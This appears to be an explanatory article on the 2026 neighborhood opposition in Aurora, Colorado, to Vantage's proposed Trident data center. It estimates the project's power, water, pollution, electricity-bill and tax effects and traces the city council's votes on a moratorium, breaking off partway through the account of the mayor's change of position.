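# Join Unite and the fight over Vantage's Trident data center in Aurora, Colorado

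## What was the Trident project, and who could approve it?

Residents of northeast Aurora, a large city on the eastern edge of Denver, Colorado, formed the nonprofit Join Unite to oppose Trident, a data center that Vantage Data Centers planned near their homes. Vantage gave up the site in November 2026, and the group then turned its attention to Microsoft's application for another data center nearby, according to The Denver Focal's *Microsoft Data Center Application Slips In Hours Before Aurora's Moratorium Vote* (2026).

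A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. Nearly everything people do online depends on one, as O'Brien points out in *The community of Denver neighbors organizing against a data center*. After touring one in June 2026, Amy Wiles, who represents fast-growing eastern Aurora on the city council, told residents she had not realized the "cloud" was a data center, according to Axios' *Aurora mulls data center limits* (2026).

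The computers run day and night and turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the building needs heavy cooling equipment. Its customers won't tolerate outages, so it also needs its own generators for when the grid fails. AI has increased the need for both, because the chips that train and run AI models draw far more power than ordinary servers and developers install them by the thousand. O'Brien cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that the power demand of US data centers could grow fivefold between 2024 and 2035. Denver7's *Data Center could use more power than DIA* reports that the developer CoreSite expects its Denver campus to use up to 75 megawatts, while Denver International Airport uses about 45.

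Growth on that scale has met resistance across the United States. Local opposition stalled or defeated more than $150 billion worth of projects in 2025, according to a count by the tracker Data Center Watch cited in *The data center backlash that’s uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026). In June 2026 New York's legislature passed a statewide halt on large new data centers, and Seattle had recently adopted its own. A month later the developer QTS, which also has a campus in Aurora, gave up its part of a 2,100-acre project in Virginia after years of lawsuits from residents and preservation groups, according to Tom's Hardware's *Blackstone-owned QTS abandons planned world’s largest data center campus*. One mayor told Fortune (2026) that the messages he received about a proposed project ran "999 to one against".

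### The company and its plan

Vantage builds very large data centers and rents their capacity to other companies. Vantage Data Centers (2025) describes its customers as "the world's most influential AI and cloud providers". The company operates in North America, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. In September 2025 Vantage announced a $1.6 billion investment in its Asian business, led by affiliates of two state investors, Singapore's GIC and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority. A year later it secured $2 billion in credit for early-stage projects in North America.

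Vantage's buildings elsewhere serve the largest AI developers. Construction Owners, a trade publication, links its ten-building campus in Shackelford County, Texas, to Oracle and OpenAI, and in Data Centre Magazine (2025) an OpenAI vice president praises another Vantage project. Those campuses make an AI tenant for Trident plausible, but Vantage could equally have rented the space to a cloud company with a broad mix of customers.

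Vantage submitted Trident to the city as a site plan, case number DA-1707-46. A site plan is the set of drawings and documents that show what a developer will build on a piece of land. Baxtel's *Vantage*, an entry in a data center industry directory, lists two two-story buildings totaling about 860,000 square feet on a 108-acre lot at 23001 East 48th Avenue. It names Xcel Energy, the region's electric utility, as the power supplier and gives 2028 as the planned year, presumably for opening.

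City records are consistent with the project's case number and address. In 2022 Aurora's planning commission voted on rezoning Windler, the development area around the site, under the number DA-1707-07, which belongs to the same series as Trident's case number. The City of Aurora (2022) placed that land on both sides of highway E-470 at 48th Avenue, which fits the project's address. The acreage and floor area come from the directory and are best treated as approximate.

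Taken at face value, they describe a large project that would have covered little of its site. The two buildings would have averaged 430,000 square feet each, slightly less than a building on Vantage's Texas campus that measures 453,385 square feet and has an estimated cost of $1.3 billion, according to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026). If each building's two floors were equal in size, the pair would have covered about 9% of the lot. The rest could have held an electrical substation, cooling equipment, generators and parking, or been left empty. The buildings' placement on the 108 acres therefore mattered a good deal to the people next door.

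Baxtel's public entry doesn't list Trident's power demand, the figure neighbors would most want, but Vantage's Texas campus allows a rough estimate. Construction Owners reports that the campus has 3.7 million square feet and enough generation to support up to 1.4 gigawatts of computing, or about 380 watts per square foot. At that density, Trident would have drawn about 325 megawatts, roughly seven times what the airport uses. That estimate is probably too high, because the Texas campus generates its own electricity and is meant for training large AI models, about the most power-intensive work a data center can do, whereas Trident would have depended on what Xcel could deliver. Even at a quarter of the Texas density, Trident would have drawn about 80 megawatts, slightly more than CoreSite's figure for its whole Denver campus.

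The number of backup generators is equally uncertain. It can't be estimated from the Texas project, where 197 of the 210 generators are the main power supply and only 13 are for emergencies. A data center on the Xcel grid would run its generators during outages and regular tests, and would need enough of them to carry most or all of its load.

Marshall Brown, the general manager of Aurora Water, told residents in the summer of 2026 that city standards effectively prohibit data centers that rely heavily on evaporative cooling, Axios reported. Evaporative cooling uses the least electricity of any method, but it consumes water because it removes heat by letting the water evaporate. Trident would therefore most likely have used some kind of closed loop, in which the same liquid circulates between the computers and outdoor equipment that releases the heat into the air. Vantage has such a system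 at the campus that Data Centre Magazine describes. A closed loop saves water but generally uses more electricity, and its outdoor fans make noise.

### The site

E-470 is a toll highway around the eastern side of the Denver area. East 48th Avenue crosses it near Aurora's northern end, and Windler lies on both sides of that crossing. To the west is Green Valley Ranch, a large residential district that is partly in Denver and partly in Aurora and includes a subdivision called the Reserve. *Aurora neighbors plan to flood City Council Monday* (Harford, 2026), a report in the local newspaper Sentinel Colorado, links all three places to the dispute. Microsoft's site, near East 56th Avenue and E-470, is roughly a mile north of Trident's.

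The distance from Trident's planned walls to the nearest house would settle much of the argument about the project. Most accounts describe the homes only as "near", and Baxtel's entry gives distances only to other data centers. This leaves unclear how far the nearest house is from the edge of the lot and how far it is from the machinery. On a lot this size, those distances could differ by hundreds of feet.

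Aurora had nine data centers by the summer of 2026, and QTS's campus stands less than four miles from the Trident address. In March 2022, a change to the plan for 716 vacant acres north of 56th Avenue came before the planning commission. The City of Aurora (2022) described the change as making room for a data center on the east side of E-470. Vantage also held 35 acres for possible expansion at East 48th Avenue and E-470, about half a mile from the first Trident building, according to Baxtel's *Vantage* listings.

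### How Aurora approves a building

Approval in Aurora goes from the general to the particular. Zoning comes first and settles what kinds of use a piece of land may have at all. For a large tract, a master plan then lays out the roads and the broad areas for houses, industry and shops. Last comes the site plan for an actual building. Different people decide at each stage, and the table of powers in the City of Aurora's *Zoning and Subdivision Procedures* comes down to this:

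| Application | City staff | Planning commission | City council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezoning | Recommend | Recommends | Decides |
| Master plan | Recommend | Decides | Can hear an appeal or call the decision up |
| Conditional use | Recommend | Decides | Can hear an appeal or call the decision up |
| Site plan | Decide, in the ordinary case | Decides if the plan needs adjustments | Can hear an appeal or call the decision up |

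The planning commission is an appointed board, and the council is elected. To "call up" a decision means the council takes it over for review without an appeal.

Windler's rezoning is an example of the first stage. The landowner, GVP Windler LLC, applied, city staff recommended approval, and the commission voted six to none in favor, sending the application to a council meeting scheduled for April 25, 2022. That November the commission backed a citywide change to the zoning code's text on data centers, again by six to none, according to the City of Aurora's *Summary of Planning and Zoning Commission Votes* (2022). So the city was considering where data centers belong well before most residents were. In the summer of 2026, city manager Jason Batchelor told residents that Aurora already limited their locations.

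The city reviews a site plan in cycles. The developer submits the documents, city staff return comments, and the developer revises the plan for the next cycle. The city sets a formal start date for each cycle by letter, which later became important in the argument over Microsoft. At this stage, staff check the plan against existing rules and do not reconsider whether the land should hold a data center.

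If Trident met every standard and its zoning allowed data centers outright, city staff could have approved it without a vote by the commission or the council, unless somebody appealed or the council stepped in. In the code's table, a site plan has one decision and, unlike a conditional use, no recommendation before it, which fits a decision by staff. The commission gets involved when a developer asks for adjustments, meaning departures from the usual standards. A convenience store asked for adjustments in 2021. The commission heard the case on March 24, and the City of Aurora (2021) gave the council until April 26 to call it up for review.

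Notice to neighbors depends on much the same distinction. Rezonings, master plans and conditional uses all involve a public hearing, which a city ordinarily has to announce in advance to the owners of nearby property. A staff decision on a site plan does not need a hearing, so residents can learn of it late or by accident. "We were blindsided by it," Ray Czaplewski said in Harford's report of September 28, 2026. That could have happened even if the city followed its procedure exactly. If Trident relied on the 2022 rezoning, the public's best chance to object came that spring, before some residents had bought their houses in Windler.

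Aurora has no authority over a data center's effects on the energy supply, Denver7 reported in August 2026. The state's Public Utilities Commission and Xcel are responsible for those, so the city could not address residents' concerns about electricity bills.

In October 2026, Trident's site plan was still in city review. Vantage had doubts about the location and was looking for another site, and it asked Aurora to hold off on new rules and a moratorium while it searched, according to *Trident data center asks Aurora for pause on new regs, moratorium* (Harford, 2026). A moratorium is a temporary halt on accepting or approving a kind of development while a government writes rules for it. Denver had already imposed a one-year moratorium on data centers, and neighboring Jefferson County had imposed one for ten months.

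The rules Aurora later considered depend on two more terms. A setback is the minimum distance a building must keep from something else, here from homes or land zoned for them. A conditional use is one that the zoning allows only after the city approves the particular case. A proposal on the council's agenda for December 7, 2026 would ban data centers within 750 feet of residential land and require case-by-case approval from there out to half a mile, according to The Denver Focal's *Aurora Council Weighs 750-Foot Buffer for Data Centers as Microsoft Project Looms* (2026). For a project like Trident, the approval requirement could matter as much as the ban, because a conditional use goes to the planning commission, with a hearing that neighbors can attend before anyone decides.

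## What would the data center have cost or brought its neighbors?

Trident's nearest neighbors would have breathed the most exhaust from its generators, and they would have lost the most if nearby homes became harder to sell. Its other costs and benefits would have reached people across Aurora or all of Xcel's Colorado customers. Most of those costs and benefits would have been about the same if Vantage had built a few miles away.

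Sentinel Colorado argued in an October editorial, *Only facts and details can solve Aurora's data center dilemma* (2026), that Aurora needed "vetted, site-specific evidence" to tell real hazards from speculation. Much of the argument was more general and repeated what people say about data centers everywhere. Focal News' *Vantage Data Centers Abandons Trident Site in Aurora* (2026) reported that supporters of data centers in Aurora cited construction jobs and tax revenue, while critics raised concerns about the electric grid and water.

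Vantage never built Trident, so its effects can only be estimated from data centers elsewhere. Its floor area suggests it would have needed between 80 and 325 megawatts of power. The high figure assumes it would have used as much power for its size as Vantage's AI campus in Texas.

### Generator exhaust

Data centers commonly use diesel engines for backup power because fuel stored on site is still available when the grid fails. Batteries power the computers while the engines start. An engine that has sat idle for months may not start, so operators test them regularly. Opponents of a data center in Colorado Springs objected to noise and fumes from monthly tests, according to Axios' *Revolt over data center points to rising resistance in Colorado Springs* (2026).

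Outages add to those hours, and so can deals with a utility. *Data Center Impacts on the Environment, Public Health, and Energy Costs* (Vilonen, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026), a memo by the Colorado legislature's nonpartisan staff, describes a 2025 US Environmental Protection Agency decision that lets backup generators run for up to 50 hours a year outside emergencies under a financial arrangement with another party. For example, a utility might pay a data center to switch to its own engines when the grid is short of power. Such shortages tend to happen on hot afternoons, when ozone also forms fastest.

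Diesel exhaust contains fine particles, which lodge deep in the lungs, and nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone in sunlight. Colorado already violates federal air standards every year because of ozone, and health officials issue dozens of alerts telling people to stay indoors, according to Route Fifty's *As states spend millions to woo data centers* (2026). Residents near CoreSite's Denver campus asked the company to measure its pollution and use lower-emission diesel generators.

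The largest health figures in this debate come from researchers at the University of California, Riverside, and Caltech, who modelled the life-cycle pollution from US data centers and the illness it would cause. They estimated about 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms and 1,300 premature deaths, according to Vilonen and colleagues, with a total health cost that could pass $20 billion in 2028. The burden per household could be 200 times higher in some disadvantaged communities than in less affected ones.

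Those totals can't simply be scaled down to Windler, because most of a data center's energy comes from power plants elsewhere. If Trident had drawn 80 megawatts all year, it would have used about 700,000 megawatt-hours. Running its generators at that load for 50 hours would have produced 4,000 megawatt-hours, about 0.6% of that. Even if diesel is several times dirtier than the grid per unit of energy, power plants would have caused most of Trident's pollution, and people living near those plants would have breathed most of it.

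The generators' share would still have mattered to the neighbors because it would have been released near the ground and close to their homes. How much they breathed would have depended on the type and number of engines, the height of the exhaust stacks, the wind and the distance to the nearest house. Engineers can combine these factors in a dispersion model, which predicts how exhaust spreads from a particular site. A model covering both a test day and a long outage would provide the evidence the editorial called for. The state's air regulators would have weighed that evidence, since they issue the permits for large engines under the federal Clean Air Act.

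Vantage also had ways to cut the exhaust. Vilonen and colleagues list batteries and fuel cells as substitutes for diesel, along with building in thinly populated areas. Residents could reasonably have asked Vantage for something cleaner than ordinary diesel. Trident's exhaust would probably have done modest harm in a year without long outages, but it was still the physical harm most likely to fall on the neighbors in particular.

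### Water

CoreSite projects that its Denver campus will use up to 805,000 gallons of water a day, which Vilonen and colleagues equate with the average indoor use of 16,100 Denver residents. The projection is close to an estimate based on the heat the campus would produce. At 75 megawatts, it would give off 1.8 million kilowatt-hours of heat a day. Each gallon of water that evaporates carries away about 2.5 kilowatt-hours, so removing all the heat by evaporation would take about 700,000 gallons a day.

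By the same arithmetic, an 80-megawatt Trident with evaporative cooling would have needed about 750,000 gallons a day. A closed loop needs very little water after it is first filled. Axios reported that the developer of the Colorado Springs project told residents its system would take 200,000 gallons once, which is about what CoreSite's campus would use in six hours at its maximum rate.

The usual price of saving water is a higher electricity bill, though the trade is looser than it first appears. Vilonen and colleagues summarize estimates by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, for the main methods:

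| Cooling method | Electricity beyond what the computers use | Water use |
|---|---|---|
| Chillers that release heat to the air | High | None |
| Chillers with evaporative cooling towers | Moderate | High |
| Outside air, in cool and dry climates | Moderate | None |
| Water-side free cooling, which uses naturally cool water | Low | High |
| Liquid piped to the computers, with a water spray on hot days | Low | Low |

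The last method comes closest to avoiding the trade-off. It suits AI chips, which give off too much heat for air cooling to remove easily.

In August 2026, Harford reported in *Aurora lawmakers advance rules on data center water use* (2026) that a ban on evaporative cooling would likely be on the city council's September 14 agenda. The council took up the ban in September and passed it, but remained split over how far data centers should be from homes, according to Sentinel Colorado's *Aurora bans evaporative cooling at future data centers* (2026).

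Whether the ban would have applied to Trident depends on what counts as a "future" data center. If the term includes any data center without an approved plan, Trident was covered, because its site plan was still in review a month after the vote. If it includes only those with applications filed after the vote, Trident may have been exempt. The distinction probably made little practical difference, because the city's existing standards effectively ruled out heavy use of evaporative cooling.

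Some of the water saved at the data center would have been used elsewhere, by the power plants generating the extra electricity for its cooling. US data centers consumed about 66 billion liters directly in 2023, and generating their electricity consumed nearly 800 billion more, according to estimates that Vilonen and colleagues cite. Fossil-fuel plants use water for cooling and reservoirs behind dams lose it to evaporation, while wind and solar farms use none once they are running.

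Even so, water was one of the weaker arguments against Trident, because a data center's water use depends heavily on its cooling method and Aurora had ruled out the one that uses the most water. The alarming figures describe other kinds of data centers. Water Education Colorado, for instance, repeats a 2023 Washington Post estimate that a large data center can use 1 million to 5 million gallons a day. The Federation of American Scientists' *Coloradans Should Require Data Center Measurements They Can Trust* warns that five large data centers planned or under construction in Colorado could use as much water as all the households of Fort Collins and Grand Junction together.

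### Electricity bills

Officials of Arapahoe County, which includes much of Aurora, toured data centers in the early autumn of 2026. Responding to worries about bills, Xcel's Nathan Steele said that data centers "pay their own way" and "do not raise your (electricity) rates" (Harford, 2026, *Arapahoe County leaders tour data centers amid community pushback, regulations*).

Xcel has a monopoly in its territory, and the state's Public Utilities Commission approves its prices. When Xcel builds a power plant or a power line, it recovers the cost from customers over many years, plus a return for shareholders. The commission decides how much of that cost households, shops and factories each bear. A data center pays its own way if its payments cover everything Xcel builds because of it. That is easy to check for a substation serving one building, but much harder for a new power plant, which feeds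 the whole grid.

The commission was worried enough about this to order Xcel to write a large-load tariff, a set of prices and conditions for very big customers. Xcel has 1.6 million customers in Colorado and expects large loads to account for two-thirds of its new demand, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). Under the proposal Xcel filed on April 2, 2026, customers needing 50 megawatts or more would pay for the lines, substations and new generating capacity that serve them, according to a summary by the Public Utilities Commission. The tariff might also apply to new customers needing 20 to 50 megawatts. Trident would have qualified even on the low estimate of its demand.

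If an upgrade also helps other customers, the data center would pay a share of the cost through a monthly fee, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Xcel proposes new rate scale for data centers to shield consumers* (2026). Xcel's Jack Ihle told reporters that large customers would be "paying for all the transmission we're building to serve them".

Steele used the present tense, but the tariff that was supposed to make his claim true was still only a proposal. In June the commission was deciding who could take part in the case. One applicant was a trade association of nearly 350 corporate energy buyers, according to the Colorado Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. C26-0396-I*. Two groups that promote energy efficiency and electric homes also asked to join and wanted stronger protection for households, according to Earthjustice's *Public Interest Groups Seek Intervention in Xcel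 Energy Data Center Tariff Proceeding*. Campaigners were still coaching people on how to comment in October, with the *LLT Public Comment Toolkit* (2026).

Without those rules, outsiders can't easily check what data centers pay. QTS's Aurora campus was set to become Xcel's largest customer, at 160 megawatts and potentially 252, according to The Colorado Sun (2024). Vilonen and colleagues warn that contracts between utilities and data centers are often confidential and may not cover the full cost of service. They also list a 2025 Colorado law, House Bill 25-1177, that lets utilities offer reduced "economic development" rates for up to 25 years. A data center on such a discount could still cover the costs it causes, but outsiders would need to see the numbers to know whether it does.

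#### A worked example

In its largest recent decision, in August 2025, the commission approved a plan for Xcel to add about 6,000 megawatts of generation. Its chair, Eric Blank, called the plan "an over $15 billion commitment from customers", CBS News reported. That is about $2.5 million per megawatt, so supplying an 80-megawatt data center would cost roughly $200 million. Suppose Xcel recovers a tenth of that, or $20 million, each year and that any shortfall is split equally among its 1.6 million customers.

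| What the data center does | Cost to everyone else per year | Per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the full $20 million | None | $0 |
| Pays ordinary rates that bring in only $14 million | $6 million | $3.75 |
| Closes early, with an exit charge that covers 80% | $4 million | $2.50 |
| Closes early and pays nothing more | $20 million | $12.50 |
| Pays $23 million, which covers some of the existing grid | Saves $3 million | Saves $1.88 |

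The $14 million and $23 million are made-up figures to show the range. An equal split is also unrealistic, since a factory pays far more than a household. At 325 megawatts, every figure would be about four times as large. Still, one data center changes a typical bill by a few dollars a year, or perhaps a few tens of dollars if things go badly.

Many data centers together could cost customers more than a single one would. Blank's $15 billion comes to about $9,400 for each Xcel customer over the life of the equipment. Data centers are only one reason for that spending, which will also replace coal plants and supply electric cars and heating. The Colorado Public Utilities Commission's order included protections for customers against the risk of investing for data centers, according to the commission's *2025 JTS Written Order summary* (2025).

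The table's fourth row covers that risk. Vilonen and colleagues explain that developers often approach several utilities with the same project, so a utility can end up building for demand that never arrives. Vantage's search for another site while Aurora was still reviewing Trident shows how quickly such plans can change. Xcel's customers in Minnesota already have some protection under a tariff that regulators approved in May 2026, which includes contracts of at least 15 years and an 80% charge for leaving early, according to Fresh Energy's *Commission approves Xcel Energy's large load tariff* (2026). Martucci's *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* (2026) cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research showing that tariffs of this kind have spread quickly across the country since early 2025. Utilities and regulators would have little reason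 to write them if ordinary rates already protected customers from this risk.

The fifth row contains the best argument for Xcel's side. Much of the cost of a grid is fixed, so a new customer who pays more than it adds in costs reduces everyone else's share. Montalbano warns in *Xcel Energy Proposes Large-Load Tariff for Data Centers*, published by a free-market think tank in Denver, that harsh terms might lead data centers to bypass the Colorado grid and generate their own power, and the remaining customers would lose their contribution. This is a real option for a big developer, since Vantage's Texas campus generates its own electricity. But a gas plant in Aurora would have given its neighbors a much stronger complaint about air quality.

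#### What has happened to bills

The clearest evidence that data centers can raise prices comes from PJM, the grid that covers much of the Mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest. Its independent market monitor concluded that growth in data center demand was the main reason for tight supply and high prices in the market where PJM buys generating capacity, according to Vilonen and colleagues. In Colorado, Xcel plans its own supply and the commission approves the cost, so a shortage doesn't raise bills through an auction as it can in PJM. Costs can still reach households through the commission's decisions, which the public can contest.

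Electric bills in Colorado are rising too, but it is hard to say how much of the increase is due to data centers. In June 2026 Xcel proposed a $225 million electric rate increase, the largest in the state's history, with support from its biggest corporate customers, according to Jaffe (2026). Spread evenly, that would be about $140 per customer a year. The state's consumer advocate, Joseph Pereira, said the deal "saddles residential customers" with the increase. The commission approved a smaller increase. Xcel attributed its spending to grid upgrades, reliability, clean energy and "preparing for growing demand", according to Kiowa County Press' *Colorado utilities commission approves electric rate increase*. Data centers add to that demand, as do electric cars and electric heating.

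Steele's claim was therefore too strong. It describes what Xcel's tariff would do if the commission approves it and data centers stay long enough to pay off what Xcel builds for them. Xcel also gains from the construction itself because it earns a return on its investment. The company, which operates in several states, plans to spend $60 billion from 2026 to 2030 and sees another $10 billion in possible projects, including generation and lines for data centers, according to *Xcel Energy on track for 3% retail sales growth this year* (Walton, 2026).

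The neighbors' bills would have been much the same if Vantage had moved Trident to another part of Xcel's territory, so none of this was a reason to keep it away from Windler in particular.

### Home values

If Trident had lowered house prices at all, this would probably have been its largest financial cost to the people next door. For many retirees, the house is the largest thing they own. *Proposed Trident data center proposal in northeast sparks anger among residents* (Harford, 2026) quotes a speaker who reminded council members that they too would retire one day, then told them, "I certainly hope you're not betrayed by developers and government officials." A 3% fall in the price of a $500,000 house would cost its owner $15,000, as much as 1,200 years of the worst case in the electricity example, at $12.50 a year.

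It is hard to establish whether the data center would have lowered nearby home values. A simple comparison of prices near data centers with prices elsewhere can mislead in either direction. Developers look for large, cheap lots near highways and power lines, where houses may have sold for less to begin with. In a booming area, prices near data centers can rise for unrelated reasons. Loudoun County, which has Virginia's most mature data center market, has used revenue from data centers to cut residents' tax rates, and lower taxes make a house worth more. A study there could therefore find no loss in value, but its result might not apply to a city with one new data center beside a subdivision.

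A better study would track house prices before and after a data center is announced, both close to the site and a few miles away, and compare the changes. If the prices of otherwise similar houses typically differ by 15%, detecting a 3% effect reliably takes about 400 sales in each group. A single subdivision may not have that many in several years, so residents would not have learned much from how quickly a few houses near Windler sold.

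The field was unlikely to stay empty in a growing part of Aurora. Without the data center, it might have become a warehouse site with trucks coming and going all day, or more houses. A data center brings little traffic once it is running, but its size, its generators and the constant hum of its fans could put off buyers even if the exhaust and noise stayed within legal limits.

The complaint about betrayal is also financial. The city rezoned land at Windler in 2022, so a well-informed buyer after that date might have known what could be built there and offered less. A buyer who heard about Trident only in 2026 had paid a price that didn't reflect it. That buyer would have borne the whole loss, and would have had reason to feel misled even if the loss was small.

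### Jobs and taxes

The construction unions made the local case for building. Jon Alvino, the business manager of Sheet Metal Workers Local 9, wrote of data centers that "the people who build them are our neighbors" in a November 2026 op-ed, *Skilled union workers deserve a seat at the table*. He wanted those workers to have a say in the debate over data centers (Alvino, 2026). Sheet metal workers make and install the ducts and ventilation that data centers need in large quantities.

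Vilonen and colleagues report that a large data center can employ thousands of people during construction, but those jobs end when the building is finished. Completed data centers average about 43 workers per 100 megawatts. At that rate, Trident would have had about 35 permanent workers at 80 megawatts and 140 at 325 megawatts, in 860,000 square feet of buildings. Data center employees in Virginia earn about twice as much as the average private-sector worker there.

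Even temporary jobs matter to a union, because its members make their living by moving from one project to the next. A steady supply of data centers in the Denver area gives them steady work, but the work doesn't have to be at Windler. A sheet metal worker who lives in Aurora could drive to a site ten miles farther out and earn the same wage, and Windler's neighbors would be spared the exhaust. Alvino's argument is strong against a regional ban but much weaker against moving a single project.

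Tax revenue would have depended more on location than any other benefit, because a data center built in another city would pay its local taxes there. Loudoun County, Virginia, has collected a lot of tax revenue from data centers. According to Vilonen and colleagues, other local governments in the state have collected far less because they cut their taxes on business equipment to attract the industry.

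The tax treatment of equipment matters because equipment makes up much of the investment. Only about 20% of data center investment in Virginia went into construction. Each percentage point of sales or use tax on $1 billion of servers would raise $10 million, or about $25 for each of Aurora's roughly 400,000 residents, unless the servers were exempt. Operators replace servers every few years, so some of that revenue would recur.

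Virginia's state government lost money on its own exemption. The state's legislative auditors found that it got back 48 cents in state revenue for every dollar of tax it gave up, compared with 41 cents for the average Virginia incentive. The calculation leaves out local taxes, which is where Loudoun gained. By early November 2026, some people in Aurora wanted the city to rule out tax breaks for data centers (Harford, 2026, *Aurora Mayor Coffman pursues data center moratorium amid calls for new regs*).

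Even if Trident had been fully taxed, most of the revenue would have gone to people who lived far from it. A city can correct for that by spending some of the revenue near the site, for example on sound walls, air monitors or a park, or by requiring the developer to pay for such projects.

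## How did the neighbors organize, and how did the council vote?

Aurora's council argued for more than three months about halting new data centers before it passed a moratorium on November 23, 2026. Mayor Mike Coffman cast the deciding vote against a pause in August, then spent October and November trying to get one passed.

### The August vote

The idea for a moratorium on new data centers came from residents. Before a town hall in June, Wiles told Denver7 that she had received numerous emails asking for one. She wanted to hear from experts and supporters as well as critics before proposing restrictions. She said "we don't want to hear a year from now" that people felt they had no chance to speak. At the town hall, the city counted five data centers in development, according to Sentinel Colorado.

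Wiles brought a resolution to the council on August 10. It would have paused new applications while the city wrote rules on where data centers could go and how they should limit their effects on neighbors. Curtis Gardner, another council member, offered a narrower resolution with no pause. It called for a ban on evaporative cooling and for setbacks and landscaped buffers in certain areas, such as mixed-use developments. The city manager had 35 days to bring back recommendations, which could include other rules.

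After two hours of heated discussion, the council rejected Wiles' resolution 6 to 5, Denver7 reported, and passed Gardner's 7 to 4. Sentinel Colorado named the members who opposed each resolution. Given the vote totals, Gianina Horton, the only member not named, must have supported both.

| Members | Wiles' pause and broader rules | Gardner's narrower rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wiles, Alison Coombs, Alli Jackson, Ruben Medina | For | Against |
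| Horton | For | For |
| Gardner, Rob Andrews, Françoise Bergan, Stephanie Hancock, Angela Lawson | Against | For |
| Coffman | Against, breaking the tie | For |

Denver7 described Wiles' pause as a six-month moratorium, but Sentinel Colorado called it indefinite and reported that a separate six-month plan came off the agenda at the start of the meeting. The Sentinel's version is probably right, because it explains where the six-month figure came from and fits Coffman's statement that he chose Gardner's resolution for its timeline of about 30 days.

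Other opponents of the pause talked about money. City manager Jason Batchelor said data centers had generated more than $24 million in revenue for Aurora, and some members said they didn't want to drive business away. A pause on new applications would not have affected the data centers that generated that revenue, so the risk was to future projects. An indefinite delay gives a developer good reason to look at another city, though a developer can plan around a six-month one.

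Opponents could also point out that Aurora already held data centers to the same noise limits as other businesses and covered their water use in its guide for large water users. Members disagreed about energy too. Some thought it should stay with Xcel and state regulators, while Wiles wanted "a combination of both", according to Kiowa County Press' *Aurora decides to regulate, but not ban, data centers*.

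Wiles said her resolution was a way to "get things right before we get too far down the road". The public commenters sided with her. One, Arvin Martinez, told the council that a new data center would take "what little water we have" and that people already struggled to pay their electricity bills. The practical argument for a pause was that developers could otherwise keep filing applications under the old rules while the city wrote new ones.

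Gardner's timetable worked for water but not for distance from homes, which mattered more to people living beside a proposed site. The 35 days ended on September 14, and the council passed the cooling ban that month. On December 7, 17 weeks after the August vote, it was still considering how far data centers should be from homes. Microsoft filed its application in October, while that question was open.

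Neither resolution was sure to affect Trident. Wiles' pause covered new applications, and Gardner's rules exempted data centers already in development. If Vantage's project was one of the five the city counted in June, it could have gone ahead under either resolution.

### "We were blindsided"

The August reports by Sentinel Colorado and Denver7 don't mention Trident, but seven weeks later neighbors planned to pack a council meeting because of it. Opposition to the project therefore probably formed between mid-August and late September, although some residents may have known about Trident earlier.

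The neighbors chose to fill the room at the council meeting on Monday, September 28. Trident might never have needed a council vote, so this was a way to put the project in front of elected officials who could change the rules or call it up for review. That afternoon, Harford reported Ray Czaplewski's complaint that the neighbors had been "blindsided," and by midnight she had published another report on the anger at the meeting.

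It is unclear what notice individual households had received. Some may have received none, since staff can decide on a site plan without a hearing. The approval process depends partly on the zoning. According to Sentinel Colorado, the city allows data centers in industrial and airport districts and in areas zoned for a mix of offices and industry, but in certain other mixed-use zones they need conditional use approval, and the council has the final say. Focal News reported that critics of Aurora's data centers had complained about limited public input.

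Czaplewski's complaint was believable, and it was the one Wiles had hoped to avoid. The city had discussed data centers openly since June, so attentive residents could have known more were coming, but a town hall about data centers in general is a poor substitute for a letter about the field behind their houses.

### Join Unite

The Denver Focal calls Join Unite a nonprofit and names two members, Tara Miller and Dan Bergander. It is unclear when the group formed, who founded it, how many members it has or how it funds its work. Its role in the September protest is also unclear, since The Denver Focal's account dates from November 29, after the moratorium had passed. Czaplewski and Gary Zimmerman, who spoke out in October, may or may not be members. It is safest to say that neighbors organized the autumn protests, and that some of those neighbors were or became members of Join Unite.

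"Nonprofit" can mean several things. In Colorado, a group becomes a nonprofit corporation by filing papers with the secretary of state. That lets it sign contracts, hire a lawyer and hold money in its own name. Federal tax exemption is a separate step, and the type of exemption affects how a group can campaign:

- A charity, under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, can offer donors a tax deduction, but lobbying can't be a substantial part of its work.
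- A social welfare group, under section 501(c)(4), can lobby much more freely, but its donors generally get no deduction.

Asking a city council to pass a moratorium counts as lobbying, but objecting to a site plan before city staff generally doesn't. A group fighting one building could therefore work comfortably as a charity, while one seeking new laws might prefer the other form. It is unclear which form Join Unite chose. Its finances may never become public in any detail, because exempt groups that normally take in $50,000 a year or less can file a short electronic notice with the Internal Revenue Service that doesn't list their income or spending.

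Miller told The Denver Focal that the group's members were "so excited to hear that Vantage had decided to move". Someone opposed to all data centers would have had little reason to celebrate a move, so the location was a large part of the problem, at least for Miller. She also welcomed the moratorium, and by the end of November she wanted the state to regulate data centers because the city-by-city approach was "not working".

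The neighbors came to council meetings in large numbers, spoke during public comment and made their anger obvious. It is unclear whether they also circulated a petition or met privately with officials.

### Coffman changes sides

On October 5, a week after the crowded meeting, Coffman moved to halt Trident "regardless of the litigation risk", according to Harford's *Aurora Mayor Coffman seeks to halt Trident data center project* (2026). The protest is the obvious explanation for the timing. By then the council was also considering a specific project in front of the people who would live next to it, whereas in August it had been discussing data centers in general.

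Ten days later the mayor called a special meeting to take up a moratorium again, according to Harford's *Mayor Coffman calls for special meeting to reconsider Aurora data center moratorium* (2026). A regular meeting was due on October 26, so the special meeting could have let the council consider the moratorium at most eleven days sooner.

Coffman canceled the special meeting on October 19. "Without their votes, the passage of an indefinite data center moratorium is unlikely," he said, according to Harford's *Mayor Coffman cancels special meeting over Aurora data center moratorium, citing votes* (2026). He had voted against a pause with no end date in August, but was now trying to pass one.

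It is unclear whose votes he meant, and the August count makes the remark puzzling. Five members had supported a pause then. With Coffman on their side they should have had six votes out of eleven, which is a majority. There are a few ways to explain the shortfall:

- One or more of the five may have been unable to attend. If one was missing and everyone else voted as expected, the result would have been a 5–5 tie, and a tied motion fails.
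- Someone who supported Wiles' resolution in August may have objected to Coffman's. Hers came with a set of rules to be written, and his might have exposed the city to a lawsuit from Vantage.
- The moratorium may have needed more than a simple majority. Many cities set a higher threshold for emergency measures, which take effect immediately.

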